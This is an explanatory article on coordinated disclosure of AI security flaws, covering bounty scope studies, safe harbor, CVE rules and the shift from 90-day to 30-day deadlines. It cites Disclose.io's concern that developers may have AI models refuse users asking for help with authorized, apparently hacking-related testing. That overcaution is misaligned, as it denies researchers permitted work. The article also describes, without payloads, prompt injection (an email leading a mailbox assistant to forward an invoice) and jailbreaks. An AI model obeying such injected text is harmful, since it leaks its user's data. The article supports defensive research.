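# Disclosing security flaws in AI systems, and how the tone of public write-ups affects trust between researchers and developers

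## What is a security flaw in an AI system, and what does responsible disclosure mean?

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of reporting a security flaw in a product, usually first to the company that makes it and later to the public. The people who find these flaws often work outside the company. They include academics, people who look for flaws for a living, and ordinary users who noticed something odd. They have information that an attacker could also use, and they must decide whom to tell, how long to keep quiet, how much to publish and how to word it. People in software security have developed customs for these decisions since the early 1990s. Companies that sell chatbots, coding assistants and other products built on AI models have inherited these customs, although they are poorly suited to some of the flaws in AI products.

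Security people call anyone who finds a flaw a "researcher," whatever their job. The older literature calls the company behind a product a "vendor," but "developer" is a plainer word for whoever makes the product and can change it.

### Three kinds of flaw

*The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) is the closest thing the field has to a manual. It comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a government-funded group at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled flaw reports since 1988. CERT/CC defines a vulnerability, roughly, as any condition or behaviour that lets someone break a security policy, written or unwritten. Its staff keep revising the web edition, where they add that AI systems have all the traditional problems of software, plus others that arise from the training data, the training method, the model itself and the way people use it.

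Many flaws in AI products are ordinary software bugs. For example, a chat service might fail to check who is requesting a stored conversation, which would let one customer read another's. This bug does not involve the AI model. A photo-storage site could have the same bug, and its engineers would fix it the same way, by adding the missing check.

Prompt injection is specific to systems that read text from strangers. For example, a woman asks the AI assistant in her mailbox to summarise the morning's mail. One message tells the assistant to forward her latest invoice to an outside address, and the assistant does so, although nobody has broken into the mailbox. The model receives her request and the stranger's message as one run of text, with nothing that reliably marks which instructions she authorised. Programmers of conventional software can usually keep commands and data separate, so they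 have standard fixes for similar, older attacks.

Another kind of flaw is unwanted model behaviour. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model produces something its developer trained it to refuse, for example by presenting the request as a scene from a play. A false answer requires no attacker, as when a lawyer asks for precedents and the model invents a court decision. Whether these are vulnerabilities is debatable. A jailbreak arguably breaks a security policy because it defeats a limit the developer set, but the user is usually not harmed. An invented court decision breaks no security property, even if it harms the lawyer. "AI flaw" is a convenient term for the whole class, and developers differ over which parts of it they will accept reports about.

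The categories of flaws overlap. If a model gives a false answer because somebody planted misleading text on a web page, that is a prompt injection or something close to it. An injection often does serious harm only because the system also has an ordinary bug or a careless design, such as letting an assistant send mail without asking its owner.

### How AI flaws differ from ordinary bugs

A conventional bug usually appears every time someone repeats the same steps, though bugs that depend on timing are a familiar exception. A language model normally picks each next word by a weighted random draw, so the same input can give different output on different runs, and an attack may work only occasionally. If an attack succeeds in 5% of runs, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, so an employee who tries it ten times may close a valid report as invalid.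 It would take 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the attack work even once. A report of such a flaw is therefore more useful if it includes how many times the researcher tried the attack and how often it worked. The developer's engineers face the same calculation when they test their repair.

Some AI flaws also have no complete fix. Engineers can permanently fix a missing access check, but no comparable repair is known for prompt injection in general, because the model receives instructions and the material it reads through the same channel. Developers can train a model to resist attacks, filter its inputs and outputs, and restrict what an assistant may do without its user's consent. These measures make attacks rarer or less harmful, but it remains unclear what event ends the waiting period if a finished patch will never arrive, a question the older customs seldom had to face.

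A single flaw may affect several developers at once, which can make it hard to know whom to tell. In an early case involving image and text classifiers, CERT/CC published a notice that all classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's internal numbers step by step to reduce its errors, are open to inputs crafted to make them misclassify. The inventors of gradient descent do not run the affected products, and nobody has a list of the companies that do. CERT/CC concluded that the usual arrangement, in which the vendor is best placed to fix the problem, may not suit at least some AI flaws. Language models raise a milder version of this difficulty. Developers train them in similar ways on similar text, so wording that jailbreaks one model sometimes works on a competitor's. A researcher who tells only one company leaves the others exposed, but a secret is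 more likely to leak the more people share it and the longer they have to keep it.

The last difference is where the repair happens. With traditional software, the developer releases a patch, users install it, and anyone with the skill can compare the old version with the new. Most commercial AI models run on the developer's own servers, where repairs can be faster but users cannot see them. *Balancing long-term technology evolution with short-term side-effects*, a practical guide from the security research company SRLabs, allows about two weeks to repair a hosted web application, compared with one to two months for business software and up to three months for firmware (the software built into devices). CERT/CC observes that flaws an operator can repair in place are less commonly disclosed to the public. An outsider who finds that an attack has stopped working cannot easily tell whether the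 developer repaired the cause, added a filter against that one wording or replaced the model. An attack that only ever worked in one run out of twenty may still work even when it appears to have stopped. When people download a model and run it themselves, the developer can publish a better version but cannot recall the copies already in use.

### A coordinated disclosure, step by step

In coordinated disclosure, the researcher reports the flaw to the developer privately, then publishes after a fix or on an agreed or announced date. CERT/CC describes an ideal version of this process, which the mailbox assistant example will illustrate.

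A researcher discovers that a stranger's email can make an AI assistant forward documents. She confirms the flaw on her own accounts, without touching anyone else's data. She then sends the developer's security contact a report that covers the product, her test conditions, what an attacker could gain and how often the attack worked. SRLabs advises researchers to propose a timeline at this point, so that both sides know what to expect, and not to ask for money, because the company may take the request for blackmail. The exception is a bug bounty, a programme in which a company has promised in advance to pay for valid reports. Many companies run theirs through platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd. *The platformization of cybersecurity* describes how these platforms make money by connecting independent researchers with client organisations. SRLabs notes that in most bounty programmes the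 company decides if and when the flaw is made public.

The developer's triage staff receive the report and decide whether it is valid and urgent. They acknowledge it quickly, try to reproduce the attack and, if the report holds up, add it to the queue. A valid report may still wait, since engineers rarely have time for every problem on the day it arrives. CERT/CC urges companies to assume at this stage that a person who took the trouble to write is probably well-meaning.

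Engineers now look for the cause and work on a fix. The developer tells the researcher what it plans and when it expects to finish, and she agrees to publish on the same day. Until then both sides are under an embargo, meaning that those who know of the flaw keep it private. She may test the fix before release, which helps the developer because she knows the attack better than anyone there. Near the end of the embargo, the two sides draft their public notices and exchange them for comment.

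They also obtain an identifier from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that gives each software vulnerability a standard label. Readers can then tell when a company notice, a blog post and a news story concern the same flaw. Some developers are authorised to assign these identifiers themselves; otherwise either side can request one from the CVE programme. On the agreed date, the developer and the researcher publish, the catalogue entry appears, and the US National Vulnerability Database adds details such as a severity score.

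A coordinator is a third party who carries messages between the researcher and the developer and helps settle disputes, though many cases do not need one. CERT/CC offers to coordinate when the developer does not answer, when several developers are affected, when one side is new to the process, or when the two sides disagree about whether the flaw exists or how serious it is. In such a disagreement, its staff may be able to test the claim independently. If the developer never responds, CERT/CC considers it acceptable for the researcher to publish anyway, but recommends sending the developer a draft first.

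CERT/CC and SRLabs order the final steps of disclosure differently. In CERT/CC's sequence, the public learns of the flaw and its remedy, and then the owners of affected systems install the patch. SRLabs puts installation before publicity, though the reason it gives for publicity is to get users to install patches. The developer of a hosted AI product can finish the whole repair before the public learns of the flaw. Publication is then no longer needed to get users to update, so it needs another purpose: warning people whose data may already have leaked, helping other developers with the same weakness, or letting outsiders judge the repair.

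Real disclosures can go much less smoothly than the ideal. In *A Mixed Methods Probe into the Direct Disclosure of Software Vulnerabilities*, Ruohonen, Hyrynsalmi and Leppänen reproduce one researcher's 2011 log about a product from the software company CyberLink. The researcher found the bug on 10 October and wrote to the company the next day. CyberLink replied within the day and asked for a proof of concept, a demonstration that the attack works, which the researcher sent at once. On 27 October the researcher also submitted the case to CERT. CyberLink wrote on 31 October that it would look into the demonstration, and on 9 November it updated the product, but the demonstration still worked on the new version. After no further response, the researcher published it on 9 December, 59 days after first contacting the company.

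Ruohonen and colleagues took that log from a public archive of attack code, where they reviewed 4,867 entries by hand. They concluded that developers were still reluctant to deal with researchers through the 2000s and into the early 2010s, a familiar complaint from earlier decades. Every case in such an archive ended with someone publishing a working attack, so disclosures that ended quietly and amicably are probably under-represented. The dates also come from the researchers who reported the flaws.

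### From Bugtraq to 90 days

People who rejected secrecy began the open argument over these customs. In November 1993 Scott Chasin founded Bugtraq, a mailing list where anyone could post a vulnerability whether or not the company had responded. At the time many companies were not producing patches at all. The list had about 2,500 subscribers in May 1995 and more than 40,000 by February 2000. README's *From subversives to CEOs*, a history of the period, describes it as a major node of the full disclosure movement. Full disclosure means publishing the details of a flaw to everyone at once, without waiting for a fix.

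Its supporters argued that publicity forces companies to act and lets users protect themselves in the meantime. They also doubted that secrecy worked. A writer for USENIX (1999), an association of computing specialists, reasoned that if one person has found a flaw, somebody else probably has or soon will, so users are better off knowing about it even if there is no patch. Goerzen and Coleman, in *Wearing Many Hats*, draw on dozens of interviews and on archives to show how open publication also helped 1990s hackers, whom officials and the press had treated as criminals, establish themselves as employable experts. Public write-ups have served as both warnings and professional credentials ever since.

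CERT/CC, whose caution had been one of the frustrations that led to Bugtraq, moved closer to Bugtraq's position in October 2000. In *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Hernan (2000) told Bugtraq's readers that the centre would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch existed. Government Technology reported that CERT would still not publish exploits, the code that puts a flaw to use. CERT/CC's current *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps the 45 days but allows exceptions, such as earlier publication when attackers are already using a flaw, or later publication when a repair requires a change to an established technical standard.

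Google's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010) proposed 60 days as a reasonable upper limit for fixing a critical flaw in widely used software. In July 2014 Google set up Project Zero, a team of full-time researchers who look for flaws in any widely used software, including other companies' products. In *Announcing Project Zero*, Evans (2014) promised to report each bug only to the software's maker and to record it in a database where the public could see how long the maker took. He gave no deadline more specific than "a reasonable time". The team's limit was 90 days, and when Google (2015) extended the rule to its other researchers, it defended that limit as a middle course between CERT's 45 days and the 120 days allowed by the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities from their finders. Google also added a grace period of up to 14 days for developers that had already scheduled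 a patch. It is less settled how well such deadlines suit AI flaws.

Bugtraq became inactive in early 2021, and its new owner relaunched it in August 2026. Jeff Moss, founder of the DEF CON hacker conference, wrote in a welcome message that "the bug belongs to the finder" (Bugtraq, 2026).

### "Responsible" or "coordinated"

Reporting a flaw privately and publishing it later has long been called responsible disclosure, and many people still use the name. Critics object that it implies a researcher who stops waiting for the company is irresponsible, whatever the company has done in the meantime, even though the company may well be the irresponsible one. Google made this objection in 2010, calling the name "emotionally loaded". It said that more and more vendors were invoking the principle to delay repairs indefinitely, sometimes for years, while criminals found the same flaws with the same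 tools.

Microsoft dropped "responsible" in the same month, for partly different reasons. Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), by Katie Moussouris, conceded that the word was too subjective, noted that the drafters of an international standard had already removed it from their title, and proposed "coordinated" as a plain description of what the two sides do. CERT/CC later adopted the same term, arguing that people always judge responsible behaviour by their own values. Finders, for example, call vendors irresponsible for patching slowly, and vendors say the same of finders who publish without a patch.

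The new name no longer implied that researchers who disclosed differently were irresponsible, but it did not settle when a researcher may publish. Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) said the new approach was no "huge departure" from the old one. The finder should still give the company the chance to offer a fully tested fix, and details should come out earlier only if attacks were already under way, and then in consultation with the company. Google wanted a deadline after which the researcher would publish regardless. Both companies asked researchers to report privately first and said they were protecting users, but they disagreed over who decides when a company has had long enough to fix a flaw.

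## Which flaws do AI developers accept reports about, and what protection do they offer?

A researcher who wants to report a flaw privately needs to know where to send the report, whether the company is likely to regard the flaw as its problem, and whether it might close her account or sue her because of how she found it. A company's disclosure policy, if it has one, covers these matters. It usually lists the products and kinds of flaw that are "in scope", meaning the company will consider reports about them.

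### What the published policies accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 AI companies. They drew the sample from product lists in nine AI categories kept by Gartner, a market research firm, and counted each company once. They excluded companies that only install a chatbot on their website or sell advice about AI. For each company, they searched the main bug bounty platforms, the company's own site, search engines and a collection of security.txt files, in which websites list their security contacts.

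They found no way to report a flaw at 96 of the companies, or 36%. Another 21 companies, or 8%, gave only an email address or something similar, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and 40% ran a bug bounty. Companies that supply models had the lowest share without a channel, at 8%, compared with 68% of data science and machine learning platforms.

The team then divided the 168 policies it had found into 15 standard elements, such as scope, rewards and legal protection. Only 48 companies, 18% of the sample, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The team extracted 422 passages from those policies. Two authors independently coded the same random 100 passages and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One author coded the rest. The table shows how many times policies named each type of flaw as in or out of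 scope.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Model extraction means copying a model by querying it, data poisoning means planting misleading material in its training data, and a hallucination is a false answer. Companies readily accept reports of problems that a conventional security team would recognise, such as one customer reading another's data, regardless of the model's role. They also accept reports of attacks on their own property. They are less willing to accept complaints about what the model wrote.

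Piao and colleagues sorted all 264 companies into three profiles. They called 46 proactive because these companies tell researchers how to report at least some AI flaws. Nine of the 46, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, explain in some detail what they want. Another 29, including Amazon and Apple, mostly add AI products or types of flaw to an existing list. The other eight, which at the time included OpenAI, excluded AI issues from their main programme and offered a separate, unpaid channel for reporting them.

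The second profile, silent, covers 115 companies whose policies do not address AI flaws. The remaining 103 are labelled "restrictive", but only seven of them refuse AI reports outright. The other 96 have no channel for reporting any kind of flaw. The published counts do not quite add up, since the 46 proactive companies and the seven that refuse AI reports total 53, five more than the 48 whose policies mention AI.

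Companies that pay for reports of AI flaws usually pay the same as for other flaws. Of 33 bounty programmes that published rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same, nine paid more than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

### Why companies exclude some flaws

Eight companies excluded AI flaws that had no demonstrable security impact, and seven excluded behaviour they expected of a language model. Five said researchers could not reproduce the problem consistently, four considered the risk low enough to accept, and two said they could not patch the flaw. Google gives several of these reasons for excluding jailbreaks: a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and preventing all of them may be "completely infeasible".

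Some of these reasons are better than others. An attack may seem impossible to reproduce only because nobody has tried it often enough. Developers can reasonably refuse to pay for jailbreaks they can't patch, because they could end up paying for endless variations on one unsolved problem. But that is a poor reason to ignore the reports, since developers can still make the attacks rarer or less harmful.

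The lack of security impact is the most defensible reason to exclude a flaw, but it rules out much of the harm that people report. Piao and colleagues compared companies' policies with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of companies accepted reports about such problems. The database relies heavily on press coverage, which probably exaggerates the share of harms that make good stories. The team recommended that companies create separate channels for safety reports, track those reports better, and share enough data for outsiders to study them. It did not conclude that companies should pay bounties for reports of bad content.

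A more basic limit is that the study covers companies' written policies, not how they handled reports. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, did not mention AI flaws in its policy, yet it fixed one that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. Another company might list prompt injection as in scope and reject every report it receives. Ten companies ran private programmes whose terms the team could not see. The counts for individual flaws are also small, so one company changing its policy would raise the acceptance of jailbreaks from 3 in 11 to 4 in 11. Gartner's lists favour established firms, and the team's preliminary look at smaller ones suggested that their policies did not yet address AI flaws.

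### What has changed since August 2025

The data end in August 2025, and the policies were changing quickly. The team recorded 205 AI-related changes since 2018, most of them from 2023 onwards.

OpenAI has since moved the furthest from its earlier position in the study, which was that problems with a model's behaviour were not standalone vulnerabilities and did not suit a bounty. On 25 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that pose a real risk of abuse or harm even if they are not security vulnerabilities. The programme covers prompt injections that make a user's AI agent do something harmful or leak the user's information. It also covers other harmful actions by OpenAI's agents, leaks of the company's proprietary information, and ways to evade account restrictions.

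The injection must work at least 50% of the time. This threshold keeps triage staff from spending time on flukes, but it also excludes attacks that would still be useful to criminals. An injection that works one time in five, sent to ten mailboxes, has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. The announcement also does not specify a number of trials, which matters for attacks that work close to half the time. In ten trials, an attack with a true success rate of 40% has about a 37% chance of reaching five successes, while one with a true rate of 60% has about a 17% chance of falling short.

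Jailbreaks remain out of scope in OpenAI's public programme. The company may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps", a condition that favours the AI flaws most like ordinary bugs. It pays for some jailbreaks privately through the OpenAI Bio Bounty Program, which researchers must apply to join. That programme covers universal jailbreaks, single methods that defeat a model's safeguards across a whole set of questions, in this case about biology. The top reward rose from $25,000 to $50,000 in 2026. OpenAI evidently considers some jailbreaks harmful, but wants to choose the subject and the people who work on it.

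Google also divides its scope by type of harm. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and found that Google's reward programme accepts three of the four kinds of prompt attack that Google defines. Reports about content that breaks Google's rules go elsewhere. The survey also found that Anthropic's form on HackerOne accepts anonymous reports, while Google's and OpenAI's forms do not.

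In the 2025 study, Anthropic was already asking for reports on the safety of its models and had expanded its bounty to cover attacks on its safeguards. Microsoft revised its AI rules more often than any other company in the sample, mainly to refine its rewards, and published a separate severity table for AI flaws. In 2024, its bounty excluded prompt injection unless the attack reached another user's privileged information. Researchers who depend on rules that change this often would be wise to keep a dated copy of the policy they worked under.

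### When an AI flaw gets a CVE

A company's scope rules decide whether it will handle a report, but the CVE catalogue has its own test for which flaws belong in it. Under the definition given in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024), a vulnerability is a problem in a software, firmware, hardware or service component, resulting from a weakness that somebody can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. A flaw in an AI product can meet this test. The CVE Program (2024) described its revised rules to its partners as "technology-neutral" and expressly included AI and cloud services.

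In practice, a prompt injection gets an identifier fairly easily if it lets an attacker run code or reach private data through a particular product. Cattell and colleagues cite a 2023 entry for a flaw that let an attacker run code through a language model. A jailbreak that produces a rude poem damages none of the three properties and would not normally qualify, and neither would an invented court decision. The case for an identifier is stronger if a false or manipulated answer goes straight into another program that acts on it.

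Attacks that fool a classifier have been handled inconsistently. Proofpoint's email filter received a CVE after researchers showed they could build a copy of its model from the scores it gave out. CERT/CC published a notice about a flaw in Cylance's malware detector, but the flaw received no CVE. Cattell and colleagues attribute this to a lack of precedent for judging the impact of such flaws.

NVIDIA argues that many attacks on models should be recorded as flaws in the application around the model. For example, when somebody copies a model through unrestricted queries, the model is working normally and the weakness is in the service that failed to limit access. By the same reasoning, a CVE for the mailbox assistant would name the assistant, which forwards documents without asking, rather than the model inside it. The people running the assistant would then know what to repair. This approach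 is less useful when many products inherit a weakness from one model, because each product may need its own entry and no entry would name the common cause.

Flaws in hosted products are harder to catalogue because outsiders cannot see versions or check repairs, and Cattell and colleagues found that CVEs for hosted services existed but were rare. The 2024 rules also give the body with the most appropriate scope the first chance to assign an identifier, within a time limit. For a large developer, that body is often the developer itself. A researcher who disagrees can use a dispute process. The line between a vulnerability and a weakness or an exploit is still unsettled, and the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* record a discussion of the need for precise guidance on it.

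### What safe harbor promises

Looking for flaws can be risky even when a company welcomes the report. A developer's terms of service may forbid what a tester must do, such as asking a model for prohibited content, and the developer can close her account for it. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, point out that bans on "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection can also deter research if a company interprets them broadly. According to the speaker in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, researchers without an established name worry about losing access, which has happened at several companies, and about hurting their chances of a job there.

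Computer-misuse law is the more serious danger. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorization, and a researcher may not know whether an unusual prompt or a test of access controls exceeds what the owner allowed. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer seek charges under the act for good-faith security research, as CyberScoop reported. That policy applies only to federal prosecutors, so a company can still sue, and US states and other countries have their own laws.

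A safe harbor is a company's promise not to use these powers against research done in good faith and within stated rules. GitHub, for example, promises not to sue, press for criminal action or notify the police over accidental or good-faith violations of its bounty policy. It also grants a limited exemption from its site rules. If a flaw affects another company, GitHub will pass on the details only after it has warned the researcher and that company has committed not to take legal action against her. GitHub will not reveal her name without her written permission.

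This care over third parties is necessary because a company can make promises only for itself. Suppose a small firm builds the mailbox assistant on a larger developer's model. The small firm can authorise tests of its assistant, but the larger developer can still close the account if the tests break its usage rules. Neither firm can bind a prosecutor, although a clear statement of permission would make it much harder to argue that the access was unauthorised.

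On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced standard wording that companies can adopt to protect AI research, alongside an existing version for conventional security testing. A company that adopts it promises to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, refrain from legal action, make limited exceptions to its terms of service, and support a researcher if a third party pursues her over authorized work. The promise covers only AI systems the company owns or controls. HackerOne's guidance defines good faith as testing solely to find or correct flaws, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to improve security or safety. Extortion is the standard example of bad faith. The guidance also says that a company should not decide alone whether research met the standard, and should not withdraw protection afterwards.

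HackerOne switches on the conventional safe harbor for every new programme, but companies must opt in to the AI version. HackerOne named no company that had done so in its announcement. Adopting the AI version does not change a programme's scope, so a company can promise not to sue people who test for jailbreaks and still decline their reports.

How much protection researchers had before this depends on what counts as protection. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbor clause in 67% of the policies that mention AI, compared with 18% of the others. In *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) found that no major developer of foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build products) offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. Both findings can be true, because a clause written for conventional security testing may not cover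 someone checking a chatbot for discriminatory answers.

Disclose.io, a project that promotes standard safe harbor language, reviewed ten AI bills from seven US states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) and found that none contains a safe harbor for authorized security research that uses a large developer's AI model. Four of the bills are now law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills impose duties on large AI developers, such as publishing a safety plan and reporting incidents, and none creates an offence for researchers.

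Disclose.io is concerned that a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks gives developers one more reason to refuse when a user asks a model for help with something that looks like hacking. The user may be testing a system with its owner's permission, but most of the bills give the developer no reason to check. The bills concern disasters, and several set thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Disclose.io accepts that no authorized test comes close to this, but argues that developers will restrict any capability that could in theory contribute to such a disaster. It calls this an inference, and notes that AI companies refused to help with apparent hacking before any of the bills existed. Connecticut's law does the most for researchers, because it defines a cyberattack as access without authorization or beyond what the owner granted,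 which excludes a permitted test.

### Proposals for a better system, and what came of them

Researchers have proposed arrangements designed for AI flaws in response to the lack of channels, the narrow scope and the uneven protection. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by 34 authors that Longpre and Appel summarise, proposes that researchers file a standard report describing the system, the time, the flaw, how to reproduce it and which policy it violates. If the flaw concerns a model's output, they would also state how often the bad output appears. Developers would run bounties that cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security, and would promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules. A central coordinating body would send each report to everyone affected, from model developers to the companies that build on their models, and would set the publication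 date for sensitive flaws.

The standard report is the most developed. FLARE-AI, which several of the same people built, is an open-source form with six required fields and up to 30 in all. It produces a machine-readable report that the researcher can download or send to several developers, databases and coordinators at once. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and say that several of the intended recipients have committed to connect their systems. Their survey found that existing forms ranged from seven fields to 53, and that most collected only the model's name, although developers said they also needed the version and the product through which the researcher reached it. The only evidence so far that FLARE-AI helps comes from trial sessions with early prototypes, and nobody has yet shown that it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

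It also routes reports, which is part of what the proposed coordination centre would do. It does not store them, negotiate a publication date or settle disputes, and sending a report to dozens of recipients makes a leak more likely. In June 2026 Longpre and colleagues still found little evidence that AI developers share reports with their competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. The legal proposal has become HackerOne's optional AI safe harbor, which cites the 2025 paper among its influences. Broader bounties exist in part, most visibly in OpenAI's safety programme, which excludes jailbreaks.

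Cattell and colleagues went further in 2024 and asked who should decide what counts as a flaw. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. Under their proposal, each developer would have to publish an expanded model card stating what the system is for, how well it should perform and which problems the developer does not expect to solve within a year. A researcher would submit inputs and outputs that she believes contradict the card, and could appeal to an independent panel if the developer refused the report.

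The panel matters most for statistical claims. Suppose a developer says its image generator depicts people in various professions at the demographic rates of the United States, and a researcher submits 50 pictures that suggest otherwise. The developer may reply that she picked an unrepresentative sample. She cannot check this, because only the developer has the full data. The panel could ask to see that data, keep it confidential if necessary, and decide whether the sample was misleading or the flaw was real. At present, the researcher can only publish and hope readers believe her.

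One weakness of the scheme is that developers write their own cards and have a reason to promise very little. Cattell and colleagues themselves describe the card for one model from the French company Mistral as too sparse for the process. Their partial remedy is to count any sufficiently common use of a model as in scope, even if the developer did not intend it, though they do not say how common is enough. They announced a pilot of the scheme, but OpenAI's 2026 programme follows the older pattern, in which the company writes the scope and its own staff judge the reports. Bugcrowd and HackerOne offer researchers an appeal or mediation, but the developers are their paying clients.

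## How long should a researcher wait, and how much should be published?

A researcher who has reported a flaw must decide how long to keep quiet if the developer does not fix it. Ninety days has been the usual wait since Google's Project Zero adopted that deadline. On 13 November 2026 Project Zero announced that it would cut its deadline to 30 days by 2028. Three days later Anthropic announced a 30-day deadline for serious flaws that its Claude models find in other people's software. Both said they chose shorter deadlines because AI helps people find flaws and turn them into attacks much faster than before. Both designed their rules for conventional software, and the rules fit AI products only partly.

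### What a 90-day deadline assumes

Any deadline trades one risk against another. While a flaw stays secret, an attacker may find it independently, and users who don't know about it can't protect themselves. If the researcher publishes before there is a fix, attackers no longer have to find the flaw themselves. Google (2010) said that its earlier 60-day limit was about how long users should stay exposed before they would be better off knowing enough to switch off a service or restrict access to it. Google said it did not mean the limit as a punishment for slow companies.

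Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, argues that 90 days no longer makes sense. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* lists four assumptions that he believes have failed:

- The person who found the flaw is probably the only one who knows about it.
- Anyone else who finds it will take a while.
- The developer has a comfortable head start on writing a patch.
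- Once the patch is out, attackers need days or weeks to work backwards from it to an attack.

Anand's evidence against the first two is a flaw he reported in April 2026, which let customers of an online shop complete purchases without paying. The company told him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. A triage worker he quotes has seen waves of near-identical reports elsewhere, arriving within days of somebody using an AI tool to find a flaw. Anand asks how many other people found the shop's flaw and didn't report it.

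This is one anecdote about a company he does not name, and many people would look for a way to shop for free with or without AI. But a similar case occurred in 2026, when two security firms, Calif and Wiz, independently found the same flaw in PHP, the programming language behind many websites. Calif used an OpenAI model to find it.

Google Project Zero set disclosure deadlines because attackers regularly found the same flaws that were reported to vendors. Google Project Zero (2019) explained that if only the reporter and the vendor knew about a flaw, the vendor could fix it without urgency. A 90-day limit assumes that attackers are slow to find the same flaws.

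Two hypothetical rates show why the speed matters. If an attacker has a 0.1% chance of finding the flaw on any given day, the chance of discovery is about 9% over 90 days and 3% over 30, so the choice of deadline makes little difference. At 1% a day, the figures are 60% and 26%, and the shorter deadline is much safer. In Anand's case, someone new reported the flaw about every four days. At that rate, around seven more people would find it within 30 days, so a 30-day deadline would protect users little more than a 90-day one. His example supports fixing such flaws within days.

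His evidence against the third assumption comes from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. In late April 2026 a team called Xint Code published Copy Fail, a flaw found with the help of an hour-long AI scan. A week later Hyunwoo Kim disclosed a related flaw, Dirty Frag. He had agreed a five-day embargo with the organisations that package Linux for users, but within hours others published the same class of flaw. No distribution had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours. The embargo failed, but it was only five days long, so a shorter deadline would not have prevented this. By Anand's account, Kim had also submitted patches in public, and Project Zero considers a public source code patch usually equivalent to disclosure.

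For the fourth assumption, Anand took newly released patches for React, a popular framework for building websites, and asked a language model to help him write an attack. He had one working in 30 minutes. That time is not typical, because the attack could only knock a service offline and Anand has more than ten years of experience. Even so, Project Zero now assumes that attackers need no time at all to turn a patch into an attack, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). The team calls this a reasonable but imperfect model.

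None of Anand's cases involves an AI product. When a developer repairs a model on its own servers, attackers have no patch to study, so the React example mostly doesn't apply. Rediscovery may well be a bigger problem for AI than for conventional software, because finding a jailbreak can take only patience and plain English.

### How Project Zero's deadline has changed

Until 2026 Project Zero kept its 90-day deadline but often changed the rules attached to it. After a 2020 trial called "Full 90", Willis (2021) announced the "90+30" rule, which gave vendors 90 days to release a patch. If a vendor met the deadline, Project Zero published the details 30 days after the patch, so that users had time to install it. If attackers were already using the flaw, the vendor had seven days instead of 90. In July 2025 Willis (2025) added a public notice within about a week of each report, which listed the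 vendor, the product and the deadline but no technical details. He wanted to help companies that build products on other vendors' components, since they are often slow to adopt fixes.

Under Project Zero's new policy, called "Full X", the team publishes X days after its report. The table shows how many days after its report the team would publish, depending on when the vendor releases a patch. The second and third rows of the 90+30 column come from Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, and the other entries follow from the rules.

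| Patch released | 90+30 | Full 90 (now) | Full 60 (from 2 February 2027) | Full 30 (from 3 January 2028) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | Day 50 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 47 | Day 77 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30, unfixed |
| Day 83 | Day 113 | Day 90 | Day 60, unfixed | Day 30, unfixed |
| Day 100 | Day 120, with a grace period | Day 90, unfixed | Day 60, unfixed | Day 30, unfixed |

A vendor that patches on day 20 now waits longer for publication than it did under the old rule, although it can ask Project Zero to publish sooner. The team wanted a publication date that nobody has to negotiate. It once found a few flaws a year in products where it now finds several a week, and it says that deciding whether each one is fixed or deserves extra time is becoming unmanageable.

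Exceptions include flaws that attackers are already using, which fall under a separate Google policy. Project Zero may also publish early if somebody else already has, and it may occasionally allow more time for hardware flaws. The team waited 216 days before publishing Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors, but as of July 2025 it had extended only 10 of 2,103 deadlines.

### Deadlines for flaws that AI finds

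Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* applies to open-source software and to closed-source software that Anthropic has permission to test. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to share details after 30 days if the severity is critical or high and after 45 days otherwise, or as soon as there is a patch. It may give maintainers 14 more days if they are close to a fix. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days. If a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator.

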